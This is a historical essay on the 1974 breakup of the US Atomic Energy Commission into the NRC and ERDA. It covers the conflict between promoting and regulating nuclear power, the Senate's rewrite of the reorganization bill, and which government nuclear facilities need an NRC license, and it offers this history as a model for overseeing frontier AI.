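# The 1974 Breakup of the Atomic Energy Commission and Its Use as a Model for Overseeing Frontier AI

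## The Atomic Energy Commission and the terms of nuclear oversight

In the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, the US Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had built the country's nuclear weapons since 1947 and later also promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress gave the AEC's licensing work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Everything else, including nuclear weapons, went to a new Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which became part of the Department of Energy (DOE) in 1977.

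The law separated the regulator from the developer but kept civilian and weapons work together. The government's reactor researchers and bomb makers had worked for the same agency before the breakup, and they still did afterwards, under a new agency name.

People who design oversight for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) look to this history because their problem resembles the one Congress faced. AI also has civilian and military uses that are hard to separate, and the US government wants its companies to lead in the technology while someone monitors the dangers. No federal agency licenses AI models by statute as the NRC licenses reactors, so anyone proposing such an agency has to decide what it should cover and which tasks it should not be given. Congress first gave the AEC military, promotional and regulatory tasks together, then moved regulation to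 the NRC after 28 years.

### Fission, enrichment and plutonium

One agency held so many jobs partly because reactors and bombs both rely on fission, the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus usually splits into two lighter ones, releasing energy and two or three neutrons that can split other nuclei. In a power reactor, operators hold this chain reaction steady, so that each fission leads on average to one more, and use the heat to make electricity. In a bomb, each fission leads on average to more than one other, and the reaction grows uncontrollably in about a millionth of a second.

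Natural uranium consists mainly of two isotopes, which are forms of an element with different numbers of neutrons. More than 99 percent is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, and about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, which can, according to the Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025). Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent. Uranium is classed as highly enriched at 20 percent or more, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent uranium-235, according to *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019) by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nuclear security nonprofit.

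Reactor fuel is closer to bomb material than those percentages make it seem. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. If a plant removed only the other atoms, it would have to remove 860 to reach 5 percent uranium-235, leaving 140. It would then remove another 105 to reach 20 percent, and only about 27 more to reach 90 percent. Real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way, but NTI still puts about 70 percent of the effort below the 5 percent mark. A country that can make its own reactor fuel has therefore done most of the work of making bomb material, and can do the rest with the same kind of equipment.

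Plutonium, which forms inside reactors, offers a second route to a bomb. Most reactor fuel is uranium-238. When one of its atoms absorbs a neutron, it soon decays into plutonium-239, the isotope most useful in weapons. Virtually all operating reactors produce some plutonium, according to *Reactor Grade and Weapons Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997), an Energy Department analysis. The longer the fuel stays in, the more of the plutonium turns into heavier isotopes that weapon designers find less convenient. A government that wants bombs therefore takes the fuel out early, while a power company leaves it in to get more electricity. But the same analysis found that a weapon could use virtually any mix of plutonium isotopes. A bomb maker would still have to separate the plutonium chemically from the intensely radioactive spent fuel, a large industrial job that most nuclear power plants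 have no equipment for.

US law groups plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium together as "special nuclear material". American officials understood the overlap between peaceful and military uses from the start. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a 1946 study of international control for the US government, described the two kinds of development as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". The report concluded that inspectors alone could never police a ban on bombs. It cited an estimate that a single gaseous diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need 300 inspectors, and it argued that capable people would not want such dreary work. It also argued that a controlling agency had to do research and development itself, because an inspector cannot look for a process he has never heard of. The report dealt with rival nations, not companies under one government, but it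 still offers about the best argument there is for combining control and development in a single body. Congress was about to create such a body at home.

### Control by ownership: the 1946 Act

President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946. It transferred the atomic program from the Army, whose Manhattan Engineer District had built the wartime bombs, to five civilian commissioners appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Congress still made every peaceful aim in the Act subject to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (Walker, 2000) describes the law as focused above all on secrecy, raw materials and new weapons.

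The armed services kept some influence over the AEC's weapons work. A military officer had to head its Division of Military Application, and a Military Liaison Committee from the War and Navy Departments could object to any commission action involving weapons. If the secretary of either department agreed with the objection, he could take it to the president, who made the final decision. The president also had to approve bomb production at least once a year and decide how much fissionable material (the 1946 term for plutonium and enriched uranium) the AEC should make.

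Congress relied mainly on ownership to control the technology. The AEC became the sole owner of every plant that could produce fissionable material, except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. It also owned all the material, including any that a private laboratory lawfully made, though the laboratory received compensation and might keep the material on site. The AEC could distribute material for research or medicine, but never enough for any one recipient to build a weapon.

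The AEC's control extended to information. Congress created a category called Restricted Data, covering all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power. Such data was secret from the moment it existed, unless the AEC decided that publishing it would do no harm. The maximum penalty for passing it on with intent to injure the United States was death.

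The 1946 Act contained a licensing section, but it was of little use to an electricity company. The AEC could not license a private activity that produced fissionable material, even as a by-product, except under narrow allowances for research. A reactor running on ordinary uranium fuel inevitably makes plutonium, which is fissionable, so the licensing restriction and the ownership rule together closed the business to private firms.

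### The 1954 Act and the dual mandate

Congress reopened the question eight years later. Officials worried that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would get ahead in civilian reactors and win prestige and allies that way. They also wanted to show that the technology behind the hydrogen bomb could do some good. The need for electricity was not the main reason, and Walker finds that forecasters in the early 1950s saw no immediate need for nuclear plants.

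The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* allowed private firms to build and own reactors under license from the AEC, and gave them access to technical data that the government had kept to itself. The government still owned the fuel, and private companies could not hold title to special nuclear material until Congress passed the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act in 1964. A note in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*, records that the 1964 law left the AEC's powers to regulate the material intact. Licensing gradually replaced government ownership as the means of control in the civilian industry, though government ownership continued in the weapons program.

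The AEC now had to keep making weapons, encourage a private nuclear industry, and protect the public from that industry's hazards. Historians call the last two duties its dual mandate. Walker calls the three functions "in many respects inseparable and incompatible" and argues that the AEC gradually lost the public's trust on safety because it put its military and promotional duties first.

The AEC moved quickly to promote nuclear power. In January 1955 it announced a power demonstration program that offered utilities free research in its national laboratories, money for their own research, and seven years without the usual charge for borrowed fuel. The regulatory staff, meanwhile, had to write safety rules for reactors that hardly anyone had yet run. They did not know well how radiation would weaken reactor steel, or how water would react with hot uranium in an accident. Commissioner Willard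 Libby said in 1955 that the great hazard was that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the new industry at birth. AEC officials did not think they were sacrificing safety, since a serious accident could have destroyed the industry and so gave its promoters good reason to be careful.

In January 1956, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more fissionable material than it consumes, on Lake Erie within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Engineers had far less experience with this design than with water-cooled reactors. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that there was too little information to be sure the plant could run at that site without endangering the public. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), the AEC withheld the report from Congress's Joint Committee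 on Atomic Energy and from the governor of Michigan. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, attended the groundbreaking while the application was still under review. The AEC then issued a conditional construction permit.

Readers might discount Walker's judgment a little because he worked for the NRC, and the same view, that promoting and regulating nuclear power were incompatible jobs, led Congress to create that agency. The Detroit case still supports his judgment. The commissioners may have been right that engineers would resolve the open questions before the plant started up. But they had a reactor program to keep on schedule, and they stopped acting as regulators when they hid their own experts' doubts from the legislators who oversaw them.

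### Licenses and self-regulation

In nuclear oversight, a license is permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal. Under the U.S. Code, no person in the United States may make, possess, use, import or export a reactor except as a license allows. The applicant has to show that the plant will be safe, and the regulator can refuse the license, attach conditions to it, inspect the plant, and revoke the license later.

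The 1954 Act required licensing in two steps. A utility first submitted a safety analysis of the proposed plant and, if the AEC accepted it, received a construction permit. Once the plant was complete and the AEC had found that it met all the safety requirements, the utility received a second license to load fuel and start operating. For the construction permit, the AEC required "reasonable assurance" that the company could build and run the plant at that site without undue risk, but not a finished design, and it left open questions to be settled during construction. Walker reports that officials knew this was disputable but saw no alternative if reactors were to come soon. One drawback was that the utility had spent most of the money by the time of the second decision, which made a refusal very expensive.

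The licensing rules did not apply to the AEC's own reactors and weapons plants. Congress required every "person" to have a license, and defined the word to include companies, states, foreign governments and all federal agencies except the AEC. Under this system of self-regulation, the AEC set and enforced the safety rules for the facilities it ran.

Self-regulation can include rules. Private contractors operated many of the AEC's plants, and since 1946 the law had required their contracts to provide for frequent inspection by AEC employees and to bind the contractors to the AEC's safety and security regulations. But self-regulation lacks an outsider with the authority to stop an operation. An AEC inspector who wanted to shut down a plutonium reactor had to persuade the same commissioners who answered to the president for the year's plutonium output.

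### The successor agencies

The agencies' names changed several times over the following decades, but the division between regulator and developer stayed roughly where Congress set it in 1974. The 1975 and 1977 dates come from *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), a history of the breakup by the official historians of the NRC and DOE.

- **1947:** The AEC takes over the atomic program from the Army.
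- **1954:** Congress opens nuclear power to private firms and makes the AEC both its promoter and its regulator.
- **1975:** The NRC and ERDA replace the AEC on January 19.
- **1977:** ERDA and two other agencies merge into DOE on October 1.
- **2000:** The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE, takes charge of the nuclear weapons program.

The NRC kept the AEC's structure of five commissioners with fixed terms, whom the president can remove only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Most of the AEC's functions went to ERDA, which was led by a single administrator. The 1974 Act transferred all of them to ERDA "except as otherwise provided", and the listed exception was licensing and related regulation, which went to the NRC. Any function the Act did not mention therefore went to ERDA, the agency responsible for development. The Act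 expressly gave ERDA the AEC's Division of Military Application, which handled weapons work, and its Division of Naval Reactors, which handled the reactors of US warships.

Self-regulation also survived the breakup. Apart from a short list of facilities that Congress put under NRC licensing, ERDA remained responsible for the safe operation of its own sites and for safeguards there, the measures that account for nuclear material and protect it from theft or diversion. Because most of the government's nuclear laboratories now belonged to ERDA, the split left the NRC with a problem that the 1946 report had anticipated. Congress gave the NRC its own research office and required ERDA and every other federal agency to provide it with research services on request, at the NRC's expense.

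## Why Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission

Congress had two reasons for abolishing the AEC. Critics had argued since shortly after the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 that one agency could not both promote nuclear power and regulate it properly. In 1973 the Nixon administration also wanted a single agency to run federal energy research, and planned to build it mostly out of the AEC's laboratories and staff. Congress acted on the complaint about regulation only when energy shortages had made the new research agency urgent.

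### Early attempts to separate the regulators

The 1956 dispute over the Detroit reactor led to the first serious study of splitting the commission. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, had its staff examine whether separate agencies should promote and regulate nuclear power. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999* (Walker 2000) reports that the staff advised against a split for the time being, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people.

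Anderson settled for smaller reforms. In 1957 Congress made the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards a statutory body, ordered the AEC to publish the committee's reports on license applications, and required a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC opposed all three measures but accepted them because Anderson had attached them to a bill it badly wanted, which provided $500 million of government accident insurance for each reactor on top of the $60 million that private insurers would offer.

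The AEC then began separating its regulators from its developers internally. By the mid-1960s the regulatory staff had its own director, Harold Price, while a general manager ran weapons production and reactor development. In 1962, at the Joint Committee's urging, the AEC set up licensing boards to hold the public hearings. Each board had one hearing examiner and two technical experts, and most of its members came from outside the agency. Once the AEC announced a hearing, staff who had worked on the application could not discuss it privately with the board or the commissioners. *Containing the Atom* (Walker 1992) describes the boards as an attempt to address the conflict of interest without creating a second agency, which neither the AEC nor the Joint Committee wanted.

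These rules protected individual licensing decisions from some pressure, but the same five commissioners still ran the reactor program and could review any board's ruling. The hearings were also a weak check. No utility took an application to a hearing while the regulatory staff opposed it, so the staff and the applicant always argued on the same side, and any opposition came from outsiders who chose to take part.

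The commissioners also still saw regulation partly as a service to industry. In January 1965 they appointed a panel to simplify licensing. Its chairman was a former AEC general counsel and one member was a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but the rest worked for or advised nuclear utilities and reactor manufacturers. The panel found that the AEC was protecting the public well, but that a utility had to allow at least a year to get a construction permit. It wanted to cut this to about six months and said that doing so would encourage the industry's growth.

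The wait for a construction permit grew longer. Utilities ordered 4 reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, many of them far larger than any then running. Between 1965 and 1970, the regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent while its caseload grew by about 600 percent. By 1970, the average permit took more than 18 months, and one utility executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition.

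### The emergency cooling tests

The larger reactors raised a safety question the AEC could not answer. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to pump in water before the core melts. Engineers had long assumed that even if this system failed, the containment building around the reactor would hold the radioactivity in. In October 1967 an AEC task force reported that a meltdown was improbable, but that in a large reactor it could breach the containment. From then on, the public's protection depended heavily on emergency cooling systems for which the AEC had very little experimental evidence.

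The AEC was planning a test reactor in Idaho to get that evidence, but the project kept falling behind, partly for lack of money. Walker reports that the AEC diverted funds from this and other safety research on ordinary reactors to developing fast breeders, over the complaints of its regulatory staff and outside safety advisers. This is perhaps the clearest example of the conflict in the AEC's dual mandate, because the regulators needed data to judge the plants they were licensing and the commissioners spent the money on promoting a new kind of reactor.

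In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on a model core nine inches long. They heated it electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break, and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90 percent of the emergency coolant ran out through the same break without reaching the core. A power reactor's core was 144 inches long, and the model differed from it in other ways, so the tests did not prove that real emergency systems would fail. But nobody had predicted the result, and this cast doubt on the calculations the AEC used to approve those systems.

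The AEC tried to keep the results quiet while it worked out a response, and even withheld them from the Joint Committee. At the time, it was asking Nixon to back the breeder program, and utilities short of power were pressing it to issue licenses faster. In June 1971 it published interim rules for emergency cooling, which in effect limited the heat a reactor could produce and would force some plants to run at lower power. The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded in 1969 to protest the misuse of technology, called the rules vague and meaningless. Other critics wanted the AEC to stop licensing and shut down the eleven plants then operating.

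The regulatory staff believed, perhaps with good reason, that further work would soon settle the technical questions. Walker criticizes the AEC for hurrying to protect public confidence instead of admitting the problem and taking time to study it. The agency's secrecy made the critics' charge of bias much easier to believe.

### Calvert Cliffs and the AEC's change of course

By 1971 the AEC was also losing arguments about the environment. Reactors discharged warm water that could harm fish, but the AEC refused to regulate it, reading the 1954 Act as covering only radiation hazards. The courts agreed. But the AEC also opposed bills that would have given it this power unless they applied the same rules to coal and oil plants, because it feared that nuclear plants would be at a competitive disadvantage. This position was reasonable given the AEC's job of promoting the nuclear industry, but awkward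 because the AEC also regulated it.

The National Environmental Policy Act, which Nixon signed on January 1, 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. The AEC proposed narrow rules for carrying it out. The agency would rely on other agencies' environmental assessments, consider environmental issues at a licensing hearing only if a party raised them, and put off any such review until March 1971. It feared that full reviews would overload its staff and delay new plants.

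Environmentalists sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant, which was under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. On July 23, 1971, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the AEC, writing that its "crabbed interpretation" of the law "makes a mockery of the Act". Although the case concerned environmental reviews rather than reactor accidents, it hurt the AEC's standing as a regulator because the agency had again tried to limit its own duties to avoid delaying licenses.

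Nixon had just appointed a new AEC chairman, James Schlesinger, who persuaded the other commissioners not to appeal. Utilities protested, expecting long delays for plants that were nearly ready to run. In October 1971, Schlesinger told a meeting of industry groups in Florida that the AEC's policy of promoting and protecting them had been justified while nuclear power was getting started. Now that the industry was close to maturity, he said, the AEC should act mainly as "a referee serving the public interest". Under its dual mandate, however, the agency continued to develop reactors as well as license them.

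### The core cooling hearings

The AEC hoped to settle the cooling question for all plants at once, so that opponents could not raise it again in every licensing case. It opened a public hearing on the interim rules in early 1972. The hearing took 135 days, spread over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

The most damaging testimony concerned the AEC's own scientists. Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists told the hearing that when he and his colleagues started work, they did not know that anyone inside the nuclear community shared their views. When they met staff at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the reactor testing station in Idaho, they were "quite surprised to find the reactions of men there so close to ours" (quoted in *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission*, 2019). Ford opposed the AEC and was reporting other people's views, so his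 testimony is weaker evidence than statements from the scientists themselves. But Walker also found that laboratory scientists shared some of the group's reservations, though they did not endorse its alarmist language.

The AEC's independent advisers wanted to stay out of the argument. In *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), a letter to Schlesinger, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wrote that its advice should reach the public only in written reports representing its consensus. This made some sense, because advice may carry more weight when a committee presents it jointly. But the policy left little room for individual members to express doubts at the hearing, even though the committee had been the first to raise the alarm about meltdowns in large reactors.

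The AEC's final rule revised the interim one in ways that Walker calls small but important. By then the hearing had produced months of hostile headlines. A plan to bury radioactive waste in a Kansas salt mine had also failed in 1972, after the state geologist and other scientists questioned the site. More of the AEC's critics now said the agency should not regulate an industry it was trying to build.

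### Nixon's plans for an energy agency

The White House arrived at the breakup through its efforts to reorganize energy research. The Senate Government Operations Committee, which handled the legislation, described this history in a report dated June 27, 1974. In early 1971, Nixon proposed merging seven federal departments into four. One of the four, a Department of Natural Resources, would have taken over policy and funding for the AEC's research, but the AEC would have kept its identity and its operating functions, including licensing. The committee held hearings on the plan but never sent it to the full Senate.

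Nixon first proposed splitting the AEC on June 29, 1973. Its research and production work would go to ERDA, along with most other federal energy research, and its licensing work would go to a five-member Nuclear Energy Commission. He also asked again for a natural resources department, now with "energy" in its name, and announced a five-year, $10 billion energy research program.

The idea of the split predated the Arab oil embargo by several months, but the embargo explains the hurry that followed. In a televised address on November 7, 1973, Nixon asked Congress to consider ERDA and the new licensing body separately from the more controversial department, and to pass the bill in the current session. Members of Congress introduced it soon afterwards at the administration's request, as S. 2744 in the Senate and H.R. 11510 in the House. Administration witnesses told the committee that waiting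 for agreement on the department could delay all three organizations.

An energy agency built in a hurry needed scientists and laboratories, and the AEC had more of them than any other part of the government. The committee expected ERDA to have a budget of $4,188 million in fiscal 1975, of which $3,779 million, or 90 percent, would come with the AEC's programs. The largest item was $1,542 million for developing and producing weapons. About 85,000 employees of the AEC's contractors would move to ERDA along with the facilities they worked in. Solar and geothermal research from the National Science Foundation would add $37 million and 13 people.

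### What the Senate committee changed

The administration's bill did much more for energy research than for regulation. It would have taken away the AEC's laboratories and weapons plants, but according to the committee, it would simply have renamed what was left the Nuclear Energy Commission, kept the regulatory division as it was, and let the sitting commissioners, who were in charge of licensing, stay on without new Senate confirmation.

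Senator Abraham Ribicoff's subcommittee and then the full committee rewrote that part of the bill. They were worried about the regulator's size as well as its independence. The committee described the AEC's regulatory division as "weak and undernourished" and published these budget figures.

| Fiscal year | Regulation and civilian reactor development combined ($ million) | Regulation alone ($ million) | Regulation's share |
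|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 239 | 9 | 3.8% |
| 1970 | 229 | 12 | 5.2% |
| 1971 | 232 | 16 | 6.9% |
| 1972 | 287 | 27 | 9.4% |
| 1973 | 335 | 45 | 13.4% |
| 1974 | 386 | 54 | 14.0% |
| 1975 (proposed) | 506 | 68 | 13.4% |

In 1969 the AEC spent about $26 on developing civilian reactors for every dollar it spent on regulating them, and by 1974 the ratio had fallen to about $6 for every dollar. These figures support the committee's complaint, but the AEC had also increased its regulatory budget sixfold before Congress passed any legislation. Public criticism had already forced some change inside the agency. Regulation's share then stopped growing, and it would have fallen slightly under the AEC's proposed budget for 1975.

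About 1,400 of the AEC's 7,439 employees, or nearly one in five, worked for the regulatory division. This share overstates the division's strength because it leaves out the contractors' employees, who did most of the AEC's work. The division had one laboratory, in New Brunswick, New Jersey, while the AEC's technical facilities were worth $9.7 billion in total.

Safety research was a particular weakness. The AEC's 54 safety research staff worked on the development side of the agency and mostly managed contracts with its own laboratories. Under the administration's bill, the new commission would still have had to rely on ERDA's staff or outside contractors for safety research. The committee thought this would leave the separation incomplete, so it gave the commission a research office with its own director and staff and guaranteed them access to ERDA's facilities. It wanted most of the 54 to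 move to the new commission.

The committee also changed how the regulator would work:

- The Senate would have to confirm every commissioner, including any who moved over from the AEC. New members would have to meet requirements for political balance and technical expertise.
- Three directors of equal rank, for reactor safety, safeguards and safety research, would report straight to the commissioners. Under the AEC, a single director of regulation had supervised nearly everything because the commissioners spent so much of their time on development.
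- People who ran or supplied licensed plants would face penalties if they failed to report dangerous defects, and the commission would have to tell the public about any abnormal occurrence within five days of learning of it.
- Citizen groups that opposed a license could obtain the commission's technical reports, and could ask it to carry out new studies.

The committee gave safeguards a separate director partly because an internal AEC study had found the protection of bomb-usable material in private hands "entirely inadequate". It also added to the list of ERDA reactors and waste sites that would need a license. It named the new body the Nuclear Safety and Licensing Commission to mark the change of mission.

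With these changes, the budget office expected the regulator to have 1,923 staff and $125.4 million for operating costs in fiscal 1975, up from 1,400 and $54.4 million the year before. The committee cited forecasts that the country would go from 43 reactors supplying 6 percent of its electricity to 1,000 supplying 60 percent by 2000. The forecasts proved far too high, but they help explain why senators who supported nuclear power wanted a stronger regulator.

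### Who wanted the split

The White House wanted an energy research agency quickly, and speed was also part of its interest in a separate licensing body. Walker writes that Nixon asked for an agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants and "presumably speed up" the process. People who wanted more reactors could therefore support separation as readily as people who wanted safer ones.

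The AEC's leaders accepted the plan. Chairman Dixy Lee Ray and Commissioner William Doub were among the administration's witnesses, all of whom supported taking up S. 2744 on its own. The plan would abolish their agency, but under the original bill they would have kept their posts as commissioners.

The Joint Committee had the most to lose from the AEC's breakup. For years it had handled all atomic energy legislation in Congress, but the reorganization bill went to the Senate Government Operations Committee. The Joint Committee had generally wanted the AEC to develop reactors faster, and it had preferred internal reforms to a second agency. At least one of its influential members, however, was willing to see the AEC abolished. Henry Jackson, whom the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1974) listed as a member, also sat on Ribicoff's subcommittee and voted for the bill there and in the full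 committee.

Environmental groups were the most uneasy. The Union of Concerned Scientists, Friends of the Earth and Environmental Action all sent witnesses in December 1973. Environmental and citizen groups feared that ERDA would favor nuclear power over everything else because so many of its people and so much of its money would come from the AEC. They also wanted the new regulator to have enough power. The committee called Ray and other AEC officials back in March 1974 to answer these concerns, then amended the bill in response to both sides' testimony.

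The committee's amendments on ERDA barred "unwarranted priority" for any one energy technology and required the agency's top two officials to have experience across the whole energy field. They also guaranteed each of the five nonmilitary program chiefs at least 7 percent of the civilian research budget until Congress adopted a policy for nonnuclear research.

Industry had long complained about slow licensing. Witnesses in 1973 included executives from Westinghouse, which made reactors, and from gas and coal organizations, which had their own reasons to want a share of federal research money. The committee recorded that witnesses were generally favorable, except for the environmental and citizen groups.

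### Energy policy and safety in the final Act

The subcommittee approved the amended bill 5 to 0 in April 1974, and the full committee approved it 10 to 0 in May. A conference of the two chambers then agreed on a final text, which Congress published on October 9. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act two days later.

In the opening of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, Congress declared that the country had to develop all its energy sources and become self-sufficient. It found that it needed the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) to coordinate this work and to carry on the AEC's "military and production activities". Congress only then found that separating licensing from the AEC's other functions was in the public interest. The Senate committee had used the same order in its report, where it called the separation an "additional purpose" of the bill.

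The conference softened some of the Senate's safeguards against military and nuclear influence. The committee wanted ERDA's administrator to have been out of active military service for at least five years, but the final Act required two. The conference also replaced the ban on unwarranted priority with a statement that Congress intended to develop all possible energy sources "consistent with warranted priorities". But Congress also separated research from regulation outside nuclear power. It moved the Environmental Protection Agency's research on alternative car engines to ERDA and left any assessment or monitoring done for regulatory purposes with the EPA.

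Energy policy probably explains why Congress broke up the AEC and why it acted when it did. The conflict of interest had been public since 1956, but neither the Detroit dispute nor the cooling hearings had led Congress to divide the agency. Congress divided it within a year of the administration's bill to create ERDA. Because the AEC's laboratories were to form the core of the new energy agency, the government had to decide where to put licensing, and by 1973 very few people could have defended keeping it in the same agency as reactor development.

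Safety concerns had more effect on the kind of regulator the breakup produced. Partly in response to the AEC's critics, the Senate committee turned a renamed AEC into a body with newly confirmed commissioners and its own research staff. Those critics had also made the dual mandate hard to defend, so they had more influence than the order of the Act's findings suggests.

Historians are still working out how much each of these causes mattered. Walker called his conclusions about events after 1971 preliminary, and Wellock and Boyle published what they describe as the first detailed account of the law's passage only in 2025. In a notice of their book, the Department of Energy (2025) quotes Boyle, its chief historian, as saying that the debates behind the 1974 Act have "fundamentally shaped" the search for a safe and secure energy future. Boyle treats the law largely as a turning point in energy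 policy, and the White House presented it the same way at the time.

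## Which government facilities the NRC licenses

Most government nuclear sites stayed under self-regulation after the 1974 breakup, but a few need an NRC license. Whether a facility needs one depends on four parts of the law read together: a general license requirement, an exclusion for the nuclear agency's contractors, an exclusion for military reactors, and a list of government facilities that need a license anyway.

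### The license requirement and its exclusions

Section 101 of the Atomic Energy Act requires every "person" to have a license. The Act's definition of "person", reprinted in the NRC's 2009 compilation of nuclear statutes, *Nuclear Regulatory Legislation*, excludes the AEC itself. ERDA and then DOE inherited this exemption. Under its current regulations in the eCFR, the online edition of federal rules, the NRC treats DOE as a person only for facilities covered by section 202 of the 1974 Act.

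The Act's definition of "person" alone would not have exempted the AEC's contractors, since it included both DuPont, which operated the Savannah River plant in South Carolina, and the University of California, which operated Los Alamos. Congress therefore provided in section 110a that a contractor needs no license to process special nuclear material, or to build or operate a facility, "under contract with and for the account of" the commission. This exempts a company that runs a government plant on the government's behalf. A company that builds its own plant and sells the output to the government would still need a license, because although it has a contract, it is normally working for its own account.

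Section 110b exempts the armed forces. The Department of Defense can acquire and use a reactor without a license if the president has authorized it under section 91, which covers reactors and weapons "for military purposes". The president cannot use this power to let the department produce special nuclear material, except for what forms incidentally as a reactor runs. The Army could therefore operate a reactor to power a base, but not one to make plutonium for bombs. (The reactors in Navy warships are exempt from licensing too.)

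Section 202 cuts back the exemption for contractors in section 110a by giving the NRC authority over certain ERDA facilities. It leaves in force the exemption for the Defense Department in section 110b. A demonstration reactor that ERDA built for the power industry would therefore need a license, but a reactor of the same design that the president authorized for the Defense Department would not.

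### The five categories in section 202

The U.S. Code's *Title 42* lists the government facilities that need an NRC license:

1. Demonstration fast breeder reactors cooled by liquid metal, if they supply power to a utility system or serve in some other way to show that the design suits commercial use.
2. Other demonstration reactors that do either of these things, except any that existed when the Act took effect.
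3. Facilities used mainly to receive and store high-level radioactive waste from licensed activities, such as commercial power plants.
4. Facilities authorized "for the express purpose of subsequent long-term storage" of the government's own high-level waste, unless they are part of research and development.
5. Plants that make mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides, under contract for DOE and for use in a licensed commercial reactor. Plants used for research, development, demonstration, testing or analysis are exempt.

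These categories depend on what the facility is for and who will use its product, not on a reactor's size, the amount of radioactive material on a site, or how many people live nearby.

In its June 1974 report, the Senate Government Operations Committee said it wanted the regulators to "develop early expertise" in new kinds of reactor before utilities applied to build them, which it expected to speed up commercial licensing. It therefore chose facilities intended to lead to commercial use, rather than those for research and development. The list was mainly meant to prepare the NRC for the industry's future plants, and only secondarily to provide an outside check on the government's own.

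The committee therefore excluded research reactors, test reactors and small exploratory reactors from licensing. It also excluded safety reactors such as the Loss of Fluid Test facility, the AEC's long-delayed emergency cooling project in Idaho. A large experimental reactor that generated no electricity could still need a license if it was an integral part of a program to show that a design was commercially feasible. The AEC told the committee that the exception for existing demonstration reactors would cover only one, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania.

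Whether a government reactor needed an NRC license depended more on its purpose than its hazard, as two planned breeder projects show. The Fast Flux Test Facility, at the Hanford site in Washington State, was a reactor for testing breeder fuel and safety features. It was cooled by liquid sodium, which burns in air and reacts violently with water. The committee gave NRC researchers the right to watch safety tests there, but stressed that they could not use this access to license or regulate the reactor. A demonstration breeder planned near Oak Ridge, Tennessee, would also use sodium, but it needed an NRC license because it was meant to prove the design for utilities.

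Congress added the mixed-oxide category in 1998. After the Cold War, the government had tons of plutonium no longer needed for weapons, and it planned to turn some of it into fuel for commercial reactors. Section 110a would have exempted a contractor making that fuel for DOE, even though a private utility was going to burn it. To require a license, Congress also had to lift a ban in an authorization act for 1981 on spending federal money on NRC licensing of DOE's defense facilities. According to notes in the U.S. Code, the 1998 law lifted that ban for mixed-oxide plants and applied the ordinary federal workplace safety law to work done under their licenses.

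### Six facilities compared

The table applies these rules to six facilities, some of which the government never finished.

| Facility | Purpose | NRC license needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinch River breeder, Tennessee | Show that breeders could supply a utility | Yes | Demonstration breeder (category 1) |
| N Reactor, Hanford | Make weapons plutonium, with steam for electricity as a by-product | No | Contractor-run production reactor, outside all five categories |
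| New waste tanks, Hanford | Hold weapons waste until a long-term facility opens | No | Authorized only for short-term storage |
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | Dispose of waste permanently, most of it commercial | Yes | Mainly waste from licensed reactors (category 3), and a 1982 law also requires a license |
| Mixed-oxide fuel plant, Savannah River | Turn surplus weapons plutonium into commercial fuel | Yes | Fuel for licensed reactors (category 5) |
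| Plutonium facility, Los Alamos | Make and study weapon parts | No | Contractor-run weapons work, outside all five categories |

Clinch River is the easiest facility to classify because it was the demonstration breeder reactor the committee had in mind. It was to be built near Oak Ridge, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, was going to run it as part of its grid. Congress ended the funding in 1983, before the NRC had issued a construction permit.

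The N Reactor is a harder case, but the law never required an outside regulator to approve it. From 1966 a group of public utilities bought its steam and generated about as much electricity as a large commercial plant. The second category includes reactors operated "as part of the power generation facilities of an electric utility system", but only if they are demonstration reactors. The N Reactor's main job was to make plutonium for bombs, and the AEC evidently did not consider it a demonstration reactor, because it named Shippingport as the only one. Even if the AEC had considered it one, the N Reactor was already running in 1974 and would have qualified for the exception for existing reactors. It lacked the kind of containment building that American commercial plants have, and DOE shut it down in 1987, after the Chernobyl accident had drawn attention to its design.

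Yucca Mountain shows that government ownership does not by itself exempt a facility from NRC licensing. DOE would own and run the repository, but most of its space would hold spent fuel from commercial reactors. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 separately required DOE to get the NRC's approval. DOE applied in 2008 and tried to withdraw the application in 2010, after a change of administration. The NRC suspended its review in 2011.

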